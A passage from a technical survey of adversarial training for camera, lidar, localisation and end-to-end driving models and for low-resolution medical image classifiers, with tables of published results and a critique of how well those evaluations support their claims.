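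*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) also points out that a pattern that has to work in many images is weaker than one made for a single image. In *REAP* (2022), a benchmark of patches on traffic signs, one adversarially trained detector had a mean average precision (average precision averaged over object classes) of 66.0 without an attack. It scored 65.7 when all signs of a class carried the same 10-inch pattern, and 59.3 when each sign carried its own. *REAP* cautions that results this good can mean that the attack was too weak, or that the detector has memorised the patterns it trained on.

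### How PBCAT trains a detector

Early adversarial training against patches was for classifiers. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), which added one universal pattern after another to the training data, claimed that its method was the first to address patches. Detectors are harder to train this way because every object in the image can carry a patch. According to *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the location-optimised method from 2020 would need n · k · (1 + t) passes through the network for each training step, where n is the number of objects, k the number of attack steps and t the number of positions the method tries. Ten objects, ten attack steps and four positions would require 500 passes.

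PBCAT, short for patch-based composite adversarial training, needs one pass. For each true box in a training image, the program adds a patch with a probability of one half, so that the detector also keeps practising on unpatched objects. It picks a random position near the middle of the box. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch. The patch is a square with side

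s = λ · √(w² + h²)

where w and h are the width and height of the box and λ is about 0.28. In a box 100 pixels square, the patch is 40 pixels wide and covers 16% of the area.

The program then divides the patch into 64 smaller squares, each 5 pixels wide in this example. For every square it averages the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss reacts to changes there. It keeps the 32 squares with the highest averages and drops the others. Inside those 32 squares, each colour value may move by up to 64 of 255 steps. The program also adds a faint change of up to 4 steps to every pixel of the image, so the total change is

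δ = M ⊙ δₚ + δ_g

where δₚ is the patch, M now marks the squares that remain, and δ_g is the faint change.

The detector trains on the altered image with the correct boxes. PBCAT needs only one pass because it uses "free" adversarial training, and it starts from a robust ImageNet backbone. Training Faster R-CNN on COCO took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training on faint changes alone.

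### Results against patches and adversarial clothing

Li, Zhu and colleagues tested how well the detectors found people under three attacks. AdvPatch puts a square patch on each person in a set of photographs. AdvTexture covers a person's clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT does the same with a pattern that resembles camouflage. For the two clothing attacks, the researchers rendered a three-dimensional figure wearing the clothes onto 130 background photographs. They optimised every attack against the defended detector with full access to it. The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN, and its third row is the robust-backbone recipe of Li, Chen and Hu:

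| Training | Photographs, clean | AdvPatch | Rendered figure, clean | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes, normal backbone (MTD) | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Faint changes, robust backbone | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT's scores of 60.2 and 56.4 against the clothing are the more interesting results, because its training images contained no full-body textures. The paper also tested ten defences of other kinds, most of which filter the image or mask suspicious regions, and none scored above 6.0 against either texture.

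The loss on clean photographs is 0.8 points. By the break-even formula, PBCAT's gain against patches would offset this loss if about 2% of the people in these photographs wore such a patch. Clean AP50 rose by 6 points on the rendered figure, though one figure is a narrow test. Both clean scores cover only people, and the paper gives no clean score for COCO's 80 classes. The recipe that PBCAT builds on lost about 13 points of AP50 on those classes, so a detector for whole road scenes might lose much more accuracy on clean images than PBCAT did here.

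Removing parts of the method shows which of them matter:

| Changes used in training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square patch | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Whole square patch and faint change | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of the small squares and faint change | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Half with the largest gradients and faint change (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone was no better than normal training, even against a patch. Adding the faint change more than doubled the score under AdvPatch. Enlarging the training patch did not help against clothing. In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's side length lowered AP50 under AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6. Li, Zhu and colleagues suspect that a large, strong patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from. A faint change can cover the whole object and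 leave it visible.

The results are sensitive to the settings. When PBCAT kept 70% of the squares instead of 50%, its score under AdvTexture fell to 19.0, and when every pixel counted as its own square, it fell to 20.4. The paper compares these settings on the same three attacks that it uses for its main results, so 60.2 may be too optimistic for a texture that played no part in the comparison. (Some of its tables give 63.3 for what appears to be the same model.)

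There is less evidence from real clothing. In four videos of people wearing adversarial clothes, indoors and outdoors, the PBCAT detector found the people in most frames and the normal detector often missed them, but the paper gives no counts. It argues that digital tests are harder for a detector because printing errors and changing light weaken a physical attack. That is plausible for a pattern designed on a screen, but it may not hold for an attacker who tests prints outdoors and improves them.

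### The same training, a different object

PBCAT puts patches on every kind of object. Wu and colleagues trained detectors with patches on one class only, either stop signs or people, and their results show how narrow the protection can then be. They measured the attack success rate, the share of frames in which the detector misses the object, gives it the wrong class or places its box badly. Lower is better for the defender:

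| Object and attack | Normal training | Trained on patched stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| Stop sign, FTE | 85.1% | 18.7% | 21.8% |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car, fixed patch | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

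The stop-sign model resisted three different designs of stop-sign patch, so it had learned more than a single pattern. It kept part of that robustness on traffic lights and cars but none on people, where it did slightly worse than the normal detector against the square patch. The reason is uncertain. A network may learn to ignore strange patterns only next to the red and white of a stop sign. The pictures of people also came from a different dataset than those of cars and traffic lights, which may have contributed.

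The protection also weakened when the type of attack changed. Against a semi-transparent film over the whole stop sign, the model trained on solid patches did worse than AdROD at opacities up to 30%. The model trained on patched people did noticeably worse still, having been trained on neither attacked stop signs nor film attacks. At higher opacities, the film hid so much of the sign that every detector performed poorly.

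On clean COCO images, both patch-trained models scored 53.9 AP50, compared with 56.2 for the normal detector. This loss of 2.3 points is much smaller than the 13 points lost by the Faster R-CNN trained on faint changes. The comparison is rough because the detectors differ, but a smaller loss makes sense because a patch leaves most of the image untouched, and the network can keep using nonrobust features there.

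AdROD, the paper's own defence, uses no adversarial examples in training. A second network turns random numbers into small changes to the detector's weights, which produces up to ten slightly different detectors for each frame. Each receives a differently scrambled version of the image. The attacker cannot know which detectors will be running, and a patch that fools one may not fool the others. Clean AP50 was 54.1, about the same as with patch training. The full version takes 13 times as long as the normal detector to process a frame. A faster version switches on the extra detectors only when an object suddenly disappears, and otherwise takes 3% longer than the normal detector.

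The table's 15.3% is a lower bound on the success of a patch designed for the stop-sign model, because Wu and colleagues optimised these patches against the normal detector and then showed them to the others. They ran adaptive attacks only against AdROD, where an attacker who knew everything except the random numbers raised the success rate from 19.5% to 25.7% at most. The tests don't show whether the stop-sign model would have resisted adaptive attacks as well.

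### Retraining on stored attack images

Chen and colleagues also did not adapt their patches to the defended models, which is the main weakness of their OpenPilot and YOLOv8 experiments. They tested the retrained models on stored attack images, so the drop in distance error described earlier probably overstates the protection.

Their stop-sign results still show what happens when the training images and the test images come from different attacks. RP2 simulates stickers on a sign, optimised to work at different distances and angles. The table gives the AP50 of YOLOv8, and Auto-PGD is AutoAttack's improved version of PGD:

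| Training images | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 70.5 | 72.7 | 95.1 | 89.0 |
| Random noise | – | 89.3 | 95.6 | 84.0 |
| FGSM | 94.5 | – | 95.1 | 87.8 |
| Auto-PGD | 98.9 | 85.6 | – | 85.6 |
| RP2 stickers | 55.1 | 40.8 | 88.1 | – |
| Mixture of all four | 90.6 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 82.0 |

After retraining on stickers, the detector's score under FGSM fell from 72.7 to 40.8. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted to the sticker pattern. That may be right, but the detector also got worse under plain random noise, which suggests more general damage. Under FGSM, recall barely changed (from 61.0% to 60.4%), but precision fell from 89.7% to 67.0% because the detector reported more stop signs that were not there. The retraining itself could have caused this, since it used only 416 images, all of them showing stop signs. A score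 on clean images would help settle the question, but the study's table of adversarial training results doesn't include one.

In the last column, every retrained model tested on stickers scored lower than the original detector, including the one whose training mixture contained 104 sticker images. The stickers had lowered the original detector's AP50 only to 89.0, so there was little to gain from training against them.

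### Do vision-language models resist attacks without adversarial training?

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, and some researchers hope that their broad training makes them harder to fool. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, fine-tuned six of these models to recognise traffic signs, choose a steering direction and find vehicles. They compared them with ordinary networks under three attacks that neither group had met in training: shadows on signs, a dirty-looking patch on the road and camouflage paint on cars. The table gives accuracy, with NVILA-8B, the strongest of the six overall, as the example:

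| Task and attack | Ordinary network | Clean | Attacked | NVILA-8B, clean | NVILA-8B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, shadow | YOLOv5-cls | 94.9% | 55.8% | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Signs, shadow | ViT-small | 96.2% | 23.1% | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Steering, road patch | CLRerNet | 90.9% | 50.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Vehicles, camouflage | YOLOv5-dt | 97.0% | 62.3% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Adversarial training made the ordinary sign classifiers more accurate on shadowed signs but much less accurate on clean ones. YOLOv5-cls rose from 56% to 69% on shadowed signs and fell from 95% to 74% on clean ones. ViT-small rose from 23% to 60% on shadowed signs and fell from 96% to 68% on clean ones. By the break-even formula, adversarial training would improve overall accuracy only if attackers shaded more than about 62% of signs for YOLOv5-cls, or about 43% for ViT-small. The fine-tuned vision-language models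 were more accurate on both shadowed and clean signs without adversarial training.

The paper's summary is somewhat more favorable than its detailed results. It reports that the vision-language models lost less than 8% on average under attack, but the separately fine-tuned models lost an average of 8.7 points, and 12.7 on traffic signs alone. It also reports that NVILA-8B stayed near 98% on attacked signs, but the detailed results show 86.0% for the version trained only on signs and 91.1% for a version trained on all three tasks.

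A larger problem is that the attacks do not appear to have been adaptive. MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe all three as black-box attacks and report no optimisation against the vision-language models. Earlier researchers developed the road patch against OpenPilot's lane-centring system and the camouflage against detectors such as YOLOv3. Because YOLOv3 is an older relative of YOLOv5, the ordinary detector in the comparison, the camouflage may have been better suited to attacking YOLOv5 than NVILA-8B. PBCAT illustrates how much adaptation can matter. Its detector scored 90.9 and 86.3 AP50 under two patches made for a normal detector, but 77.6 under a patch optimised directly against it.

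The results therefore support the narrower claim that fine-tuned vision-language models cope better than small networks with attacks made for other targets, but they do not establish that the models are inherently robust. The narrower claim has some practical value, since a vandal might print a published pattern. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) uses the kind of test missing here, optimising patches directly against driving models of this type by querying them repeatedly in CARLA, a driving simulator. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still calls their robustness to physical patches a major concern.

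Speed is another obstacle. NVILA-8B took 80 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre graphics card, within the 100-millisecond limit typical of driving systems, but a car's computer is usually much slower.

### When robustness carries over

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) ran 32 attacks on classifiers for 100 ImageNet classes and recommended testing many types and sizes of change, because results from a few can mislead. Detectors bear this out. On Faster R-CNN, training on faint changes from a robust backbone gave substantial protection against clothing that the detector had never seen. Li, Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two detectors of different designs, again reporting AP50:

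| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Normal | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Faint changes | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Normal | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Faint changes | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Training on faint changes helped FCOS against clothing attacks but made it more vulnerable to patches. On DN-DETR, it helped against patches and made the detector more vulnerable to clothing attacks, so a developer who tested only one detector would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. PBCAT beat training on faint changes in all six comparisons, but on each detector it scored much higher against one of the two textures than the other, and the texture with the higher score was different for each detector.

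Robustness seems to carry over best to a new pattern on a familiar object. The stop-sign model of Wu and colleagues resisted several patch designs, at least when the patches weren't optimised against it. Robustness carries over less reliably to a different kind of change, and does so better when the training changes resemble the new attack in strength and in the area they cover. PBCAT's mixture of strong local changes and faint global ones is closer to a full-body texture than either is alone, which may be why it does so much better. Robustness to patches on one object is a poor predictor of robustness on another, so a carmaker that trains its detector on patched stop signs would still need to test it on patched pedestrians.

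## Experiments on lidar, localisation and simulated driving

The experiments described so far test camera models on single images. A self-driving car may also use lidar, and it must determine its location and turn what it perceives into steering and braking. Researchers have tried adversarial training for all of these, though much less often than for camera images.

### Moving, removing and adding lidar points

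A lidar sensor measures distances by timing the return of laser pulses. It outputs a point cloud, a list of three-dimensional positions, so an attacker can move, remove or add points but has no colour values to alter. In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) built one attack of each kind and tested eight detectors on KITTI.

The moving attack runs PGD for 40 steps and keeps every point within 10 centimetres of its original position. The removing attack deletes the points with the largest gradients, which are the most important for detection, until 2% of the cloud is gone. The adding attack copies 164 of the most important points and shifts the copies. On average, the detectors kept 47% of their clean mean average precision (mAP) when the attack moved points, 62% when it removed them and 82% when it added them.

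An attacker would probably need access to the car's data to move each lidar point by a chosen amount. Adding points is more practical, since researchers have done it by spoofing laser returns.

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested two recent detectors and two older ones with attacks designed for lidar. The recent FocalFormer3D was the most accurate on nuScenes, a dataset of camera and lidar driving recordings, with a clean mAP of 70.5, but its higher clean accuracy did not make it robust. Attacks that moved lidar points cut its average precision by 39% for cars and 82% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

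The type of attack mattered as much as the detector. CenterPoint, which divides space into small boxes called voxels, lost 66% of its precision on cars when the attack moved points but only 4% when it added points. PointPillars, which divides space into vertical columns, lost 10% when the attack moved points and 85% when it added them.

Yet in the KITTI experiments, PointPillars was the detector most vulnerable to moved points and kept 7% of its clean score. Zhang, Hou and Yuan traced this to two of its inputs, namely each point's distance from the centre of its column and from the average of the points in that column. A version retrained without those inputs kept 64%. The two studies used different attacks and datasets, so neither ranking of detectors is likely to hold in general.

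### What adversarial training adds for lidar

Chandorkar and colleagues recommend adding adversarial examples to the training data but report results only for normally trained detectors. The 2022 study did retrain its detectors, separately for each kind of attack. The table gives mAP on KITTI for three of them:

| Detector | Points | Normal, clean | Normal, attacked | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, attacked |
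|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Moved | 67.2 | 4.9 | 64.7 | 47.2 |
| PointPillars | Removed | 67.2 | 43.8 | 67.2 | 45.9 |
| PointPillars | Added | 67.2 | 55.4 | 65.7 | 59.0 |
| PointRCNN | Moved | 72.6 | 10.5 | 70.9 | 38.4 |
| PointRCNN | Removed | 72.6 | 49.7 | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| PointRCNN | Added | 72.6 | 56.8 | 36.9 | 30.4 |
| SECOND | Moved | 69.6 | 49.3 | 65.6 | 85.0 |
| SECOND | Removed | 69.6 | 47.3 | 69.3 | 56.8 |
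| SECOND | Added | 69.6 | 60.4 | 69.3 | 66.7 |

For PointPillars and PointRCNN, training against moved points seems worthwhile. Each loses about 2 points of clean mAP, and the training breaks even when about 6% of inputs are attacked. Training against removed points barely lowers clean mAP but improves robustness by only 2 to 3 points, perhaps because a detector cannot recover information missing from the point cloud. Training PointRCNN against added points failed and halved its clean score.

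SECOND scored 85.0 under attack and 65.6 on clean data, so the 85.0 cannot measure robustness. An attacker can always change nothing, which means the score under the worst permitted attack can never exceed the clean score. Three of the eight retrained detectors scored higher under attack than on clean data when the attack moved points. The likely cause is catastrophic overfitting, since the training attacks took only one step. The attack uses the true boxes to decide where to move each point, and a detector can learn to infer the boxes from the resulting pattern.

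The attack also works poorly on detectors that use voxels, because moving a point can push it into a different voxel and spoil the calculation. At first it improved SECOND's score, and Zhang, Hou and Yuan had to reverse the direction of the steps to lower it. The normally trained SECOND then kept 71% of its clean score under an attack built for it, but only 50% under one built for PointRCNN. Since the white-box attack did less harm than the one built for PointRCNN, it is too weak to establish robustness.

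To lose less clean accuracy, the same study proposes training on clean and attacked clouds together, with more weight on whichever has the larger loss. If the clean loss is 1 and the attacked loss is 2, the attacked cloud gets 70% of the weight. With moved points, PointRCNN's clean mAP rose from 70.9 under ordinary adversarial training to 72.3, almost the score of the normally trained detector, but its attacked mAP fell from 38.4 to 35.2. With added points, the method reversed much of the harm from ordinary adversarial training, but the detector was still worse than the normally trained one on both clean and attacked clouds.

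Other defences failed against attackers who knew about them. Rotating the point cloud by 22.5 degrees before detection raised PointPillars' score under attack from 7% to 60% of its clean score. When the attack took the rotation into account, the score fell back to 8%.

### Recognising places within a fixed accuracy limit

Visual place recognition estimates a camera's location by matching its image to a database of photographs with known locations. A model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and picks the photograph whose descriptor is nearest to the camera image's. Recall is the share of camera images matched to a photograph of the right place.

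In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attacked two current models, SuperVLAD and BoQ. The attack changes the camera image so that its descriptor moves away from the right places and towards wrong ones. A change of at most 1/255 reduced recall to 0.2% or less on all four test sets.

Plain adversarial training cost a lot of accuracy very quickly. After three epochs, clean recall on the validation images had fallen by 9.5 points for SuperVLAD and 6.9 for BoQ. The proposed method lost only 2.2 and 1.4 points in the same time. Its loss has three terms:

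L_clean + L_rank + ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²

The first term is the model's original training loss on clean images. The second penalises the model if the attacked image x′ is closer to a wrong place than to the right one. The third, the anchor, pulls the descriptor that the model in training, f, computes for x′ towards the one that f₀, a frozen copy of the original model, computes for the clean image x.

Without an anchor, training can rearrange the descriptors in any way that keeps the attacked image near its match, including ways that ruin matches the original model got right. The anchor rules out most of these rearrangements. In tests without the anchor, no version of SuperVLAD stayed within 5 points of the original model's clean recall.

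The 5-point limit was part of the experimental design. Kira and colleagues fixed it in advance and then chose the most robust version of each model that respected it. The table shows how the comparison changes with the limit. Robust recall here is the average under attacks at 2/255 and 4/255 on the validation images:

| Clean recall that the model may lose | SuperVLAD, plain | SuperVLAD, anchored | BoQ, plain | BoQ, anchored |
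|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 | 47.3 | 0 | 55.3 |
| 10 points | 21.7 | 47.3 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| No limit | 56.1 | 47.3 | 58.3 | 55.3 |

When one method is more accurate and another more robust, a fixed limit on accuracy loss lets users compare how much robustness each gives for a loss they can accept. It also prevents researchers from picking the most flattering point on the curve after seeing the results. But the best method depends on the limit, and plain training wins once a user accepts a loss of about 14 points. Studies should therefore report results at several limits, as this one does.

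The limit also held only on the validation images. On test images from other cities, the anchored models lost 9.4 points of clean recall, and on two datasets with large changes of season and lighting, they lost 17 to 24 points. Part of the loss came from the extra training itself, since a copy of SuperVLAD trained for the same time without attacks lost up to 6.5 points. A carmaker would need to measure the loss on the roads where its cars will drive.

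Averaged over the four test sets, anchored SuperVLAD lost 12.3 points of clean recall and reached a recall of 46.1 under attack at 2/255. Plain adversarial training lost 22.5 points and reached 46.4. The anchored model has higher overall recall than an undefended one if attackers alter more than 21% of images, and the plainly trained model does if they alter more than 33%. At 4/255, plain training was 9 points more robust than anchored training, but that would outweigh its extra clean loss only if attackers altered more than about half of all images. These robust scores held up when Kira and colleagues gave the attack five times as many steps, though they did not try attacks without gradients.

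### Adversarial training for a whole driving model

An end-to-end driving model plans a path from camera images. Its internal modules track vehicles, map the road, predict movements and choose the route, and they all train together. This complicates adversarial training, because an attack that raises the mapping loss may do little harm to the planned path.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, add perturbations to the input of each module as well as to the images. All of the perturbations aim to raise the total loss rather than each module's own. Every 100 batches, the method also adjusts the modules' weights in the total, giving more weight to modules whose losses are falling slowly. This reweighting had a small effect. While one model, UniAD, was training, the weights stayed close to their starting value of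 1.

The main test uses recorded drives from nuScenes. It measures how far the planned path lies from the one the human driver took, averaged over the next three seconds. The table gives this distance in metres, so lower is better:

| Model | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Normal | 1.08 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| UniAD | PGD on images | 1.46 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| UniAD | Module-wise | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
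| VAD | Normal | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
| VAD | PGD on images | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| VAD | Module-wise | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.24 |

Module-wise training clearly beats ordinary PGD training. PGD training on images made VAD worse even under attack. For UniAD, module-wise training increases the clean error by 20 centimetres and reduces the error under AutoAttack by 77. If every centimetre matters equally, it lowers the average error only when more than 21% of cases are attacked. For VAD, it adds 35 centimetres and removes only 11, which raises that threshold to 76%.

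One VAD result has the same flaw as the lidar scores. After module-wise training, the model's planning error was lower under PGD (0.89) than on clean images (1.08), which would be impossible under a worst-case attack. UniAD's results look more trustworthy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also attacked UniAD by perturbing every module at once to disrupt the planned path, which raised the error to 5.97 metres after normal training and 2.48 metres after module-wise training.

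### From recorded drives to closed-loop tests

In a test on recorded drives, the model's plan has no effect on what happens next, because the next frame comes from wherever the human driver went. A closed-loop test lets the model steer, so each decision changes what the camera sees. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran one in CARLA with a single noise pattern added to every camera image. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations:

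| Model | Normal training, clean | Normal training, attacked | Module-wise training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.42 | 37.91 | 38.86 |
| VAD | 37.72 | 25.64 | 35.39 |

UniAD withstood attacks better than VAD in CARLA, but worse on the recorded drives. On the recorded drives, attacks built on another model roughly doubled UniAD's planning error, from 1.08 to 2.12 metres, while VAD's rose only from 0.73 to 0.76. In CARLA, UniAD lost less than 2 points and VAD lost 12. The attacks and scenes differed, so this is not a clean comparison of the two kinds of test, but the results show that robustness on recorded data can be a poor guide to robustness in driving.

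The CARLA results for the trained models need checking, because the paper's text gives VAD's score after training as 26.87, while its table gives 35.39. If the lower figure is right, module-wise training recovered almost nothing. More importantly, the study gives no driving score for the trained models without an attack, so it cannot show whether, or by how much, the training lowers the score on an ordinary drive.

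### The case that robots lose more than they gain

That missing number is central to the main objection to adversarial training in robotics. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) argued that the method does more harm than good to a robot's overall performance. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested newer training methods on driving in a realistic simulator, navigation by a mobile robot and gesture recognition. These methods improved the trade-off somewhat, but the harm from lower clean accuracy was still about ten times the gain in robustness. By the break-even formula, adversarial training with a tenfold ratio would improve overall performance only if attackers altered more than 91% of inputs.

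Methods published since then have reduced the loss. Module-wise training added about half as much clean error to UniAD as PGD training did, and anchoring roughly halved SuperVLAD's average loss of clean performance on the test sets. Neither result refutes Lechner and colleagues, because neither study compares normally and adversarially trained models on complete, unattacked drives. A direct test would require closed-loop scores for both kinds of model, with and without an attack.

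### Why frame scores can mislead in both directions

A score based on single frames can make a detector look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames, and the tracking software, which links detections over time, drops an object after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in any given five consecutive frames is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so the car would rarely lose track of the pedestrian.

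Attacks tend to break the assumption that misses are independent. If the same 20% miss rate comes from ten misses in a row out of 50 frames, the tracker loses the pedestrian. A printed patch can cause such a run of misses. One fooled Wu and colleagues' detector in every frame between 8 and 4 metres from a stop sign. A detector that performs well on average can therefore still fail for a full second at a critical moment.

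Views from different positions may help if the system combines them well. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, trained a model to choose its next viewpoint and combine its observations over several steps. They report a 95% reduction in attack success rate. A car has less freedom to choose its viewpoint than a robot in a room, but it collects new views as it drives.

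Errors that are small in each frame can also add up. A steering error of half a degree at 20 metres per second moves a car sideways by about 17 centimetres each second, or half a metre in three seconds. On recorded data, the error never grows, because every frame starts from the human driver's position. In a closed loop, the system may detect that the car is off centre and steer back, or the car may reach a position unlike any in the training data, where the system makes larger errors.

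Average precision also does not capture some errors that can affect planning. Chandorkar and colleagues found that attacks on lidar often left an object correctly detected but turned its box the wrong way. The planner uses a vehicle's direction to predict where it will go, so a parked car might seem about to pull out. In one example from the module-wise study, an attack made UniAD predict that parked vehicles were moving, and its planned path around them ran into a stationary car.

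The distance to the human driver's path has the opposite weakness, because it counts harmless differences as error. A plan one metre behind the human driver's may be just as safe, and a plan one metre to the side may hit something, but both add one metre to the error.

### What simulation cannot show

Closed-loop simulation avoids some of these problems but creates others. The CARLA tests added the noise directly to the digital image, which few real attackers could do. Simulated streets and traffic are also simpler than real ones, and a model may respond differently to rendered images than to photographs.

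The models in these tests also drove poorly without an attack. UniAD completed only 4% of merging manoeuvres and VAD 12.5%. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how adversarial training would affect a commercial system that rarely fails and has additional sensors and safety checks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues list tests on real vehicles as future work. The large distance errors in the OpenPilot experiments came from recorded frames too, so they do not show whether a car would have braked too late.

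A simulator also can't show how often attacks happen, since the researcher decides when to attack. It can measure the loss and gain in the break-even formula, but the share of attacked inputs has to come from data on real driving.

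## Experiments on medical image classification

Adversarial training is worth its accuracy loss in a hospital only if somebody has a reason to alter scans. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued that some people do in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in Science. Harvard Law School's *Medical AI systems could be vulnerable to adversarial attacks* summarises their argument that, with billions of dollars at stake, many players in health care could gain by influencing a model's output. In later experiments, defending a diagnostic classifier reduced its accuracy by more than 10 points in some cases and not at all in others.

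### Who might alter a scan

American insurers pay hospitals according to diagnosis codes, and some hospitals already choose the codes that pay most. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes a future in which an insurer pays only after an algorithm has confirmed the diagnosis from a scan. A clinic could then alter a healthy patient's scan so that the algorithm finds a disease, and an insurer could alter a sick patient's scan so that it finds none. Drug companies also have a motive, because regulators increasingly accept medical images as evidence that a drug works, and by one estimate the median cancer drug had earned $1.67 billion four years after approval.

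If a fraudster submitted another patient's scan, software could detect the swap by comparing it with the real patient's earlier images, because X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. A faint alteration to the patient's own scan passes that check. It is also easier to make than a patch for a road sign, because hospitals standardise position and exposure and the pattern need not survive changes of angle or light. In the 2018 paper, PGD attacks with 20 steps at about 5/255 were all highly successful against classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma.

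Few people may have reason to attack medical image classifiers. In the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson called attacks on imaging systems hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image recognition for approvals. He ranked attacks far below problems such as a change in the patient population. He also thought attacks meant to hurt patients were unlikely, since people have known how to hack pacemakers for over a decade and few seem motivated to do it. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre, wrote that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside the laboratory.

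Finlayson expected manipulation milder than submitting fake scans. A doctor who would never do that might still rotate a scan or choose the most favourable of several. Adversarial training against faint pixel changes offers no obvious protection against choosing among scans, because the chosen image is genuine.

### Five tasks at low resolution

Mouton and colleagues measured the accuracy loss most clearly. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images. The five datasets cover tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound. The retinal scans were made with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image a cross-section of the retina.

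For each dataset, the researchers trained three WideResNet-16-8 models. They trained the first normally and the second with TRADES at 4/255, using ten PGD steps. The third learned only from nonrobust features, the fragile patterns described earlier. To build its training set, they repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, which here produces ordinary-looking scans with wrong diagnoses.

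The third model still reached a balanced accuracy of 59.24% on unaltered tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Its X-ray accuracy was only 2 points below that of the adversarially trained model, even though the two models relied on largely different patterns.

The adversarially trained models had these balanced accuracies, with AutoAttack also at 4/255:

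| Dataset | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST (CT slices) | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 74.75% | 64.79% |

Normally trained models reached 88.55% accuracy on clean PathMNIST images and 82.90% on clean OctMNIST images, but their accuracy fell to almost zero under attack. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points across the five datasets. By the break-even formula, it gives higher overall accuracy than normal training if attackers alter more than about 18% of images on PathMNIST or about 15% on OctMNIST.

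Mouton and colleagues also tested the models on images with artificial faults such as noise, blur, altered contrast and heavy compression. On these images, adversarial training raised average balanced accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78% on PathMNIST and from 27.72% to 60.90% on OctMNIST. Applying the same formula to faulty images instead of attacked ones gives break-even shares of 37% for PathMNIST and 24% for OctMNIST. Poor images are surely more common in hospitals than attacks, but faults this damaging would have to affect a large part of the workload for adversarial training to break even.

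PneumoniaMNIST was the exception, because the adversarially trained model was not the best one on corrupted X-rays. The model trained only on nonrobust features also did well on them, so features that an attacker can reverse may still survive blur and noise.

The images measured only 32 by 32 pixels. Shrinking a hospital X-ray from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to that size merges every 1,024 pixels into one, so a small, faint lesion may vanish before training starts. The study also included no scans from a second hospital, and no model was trained on the artificial faults, although such training might have narrowed the gap.

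### Two normalisation paths in one network

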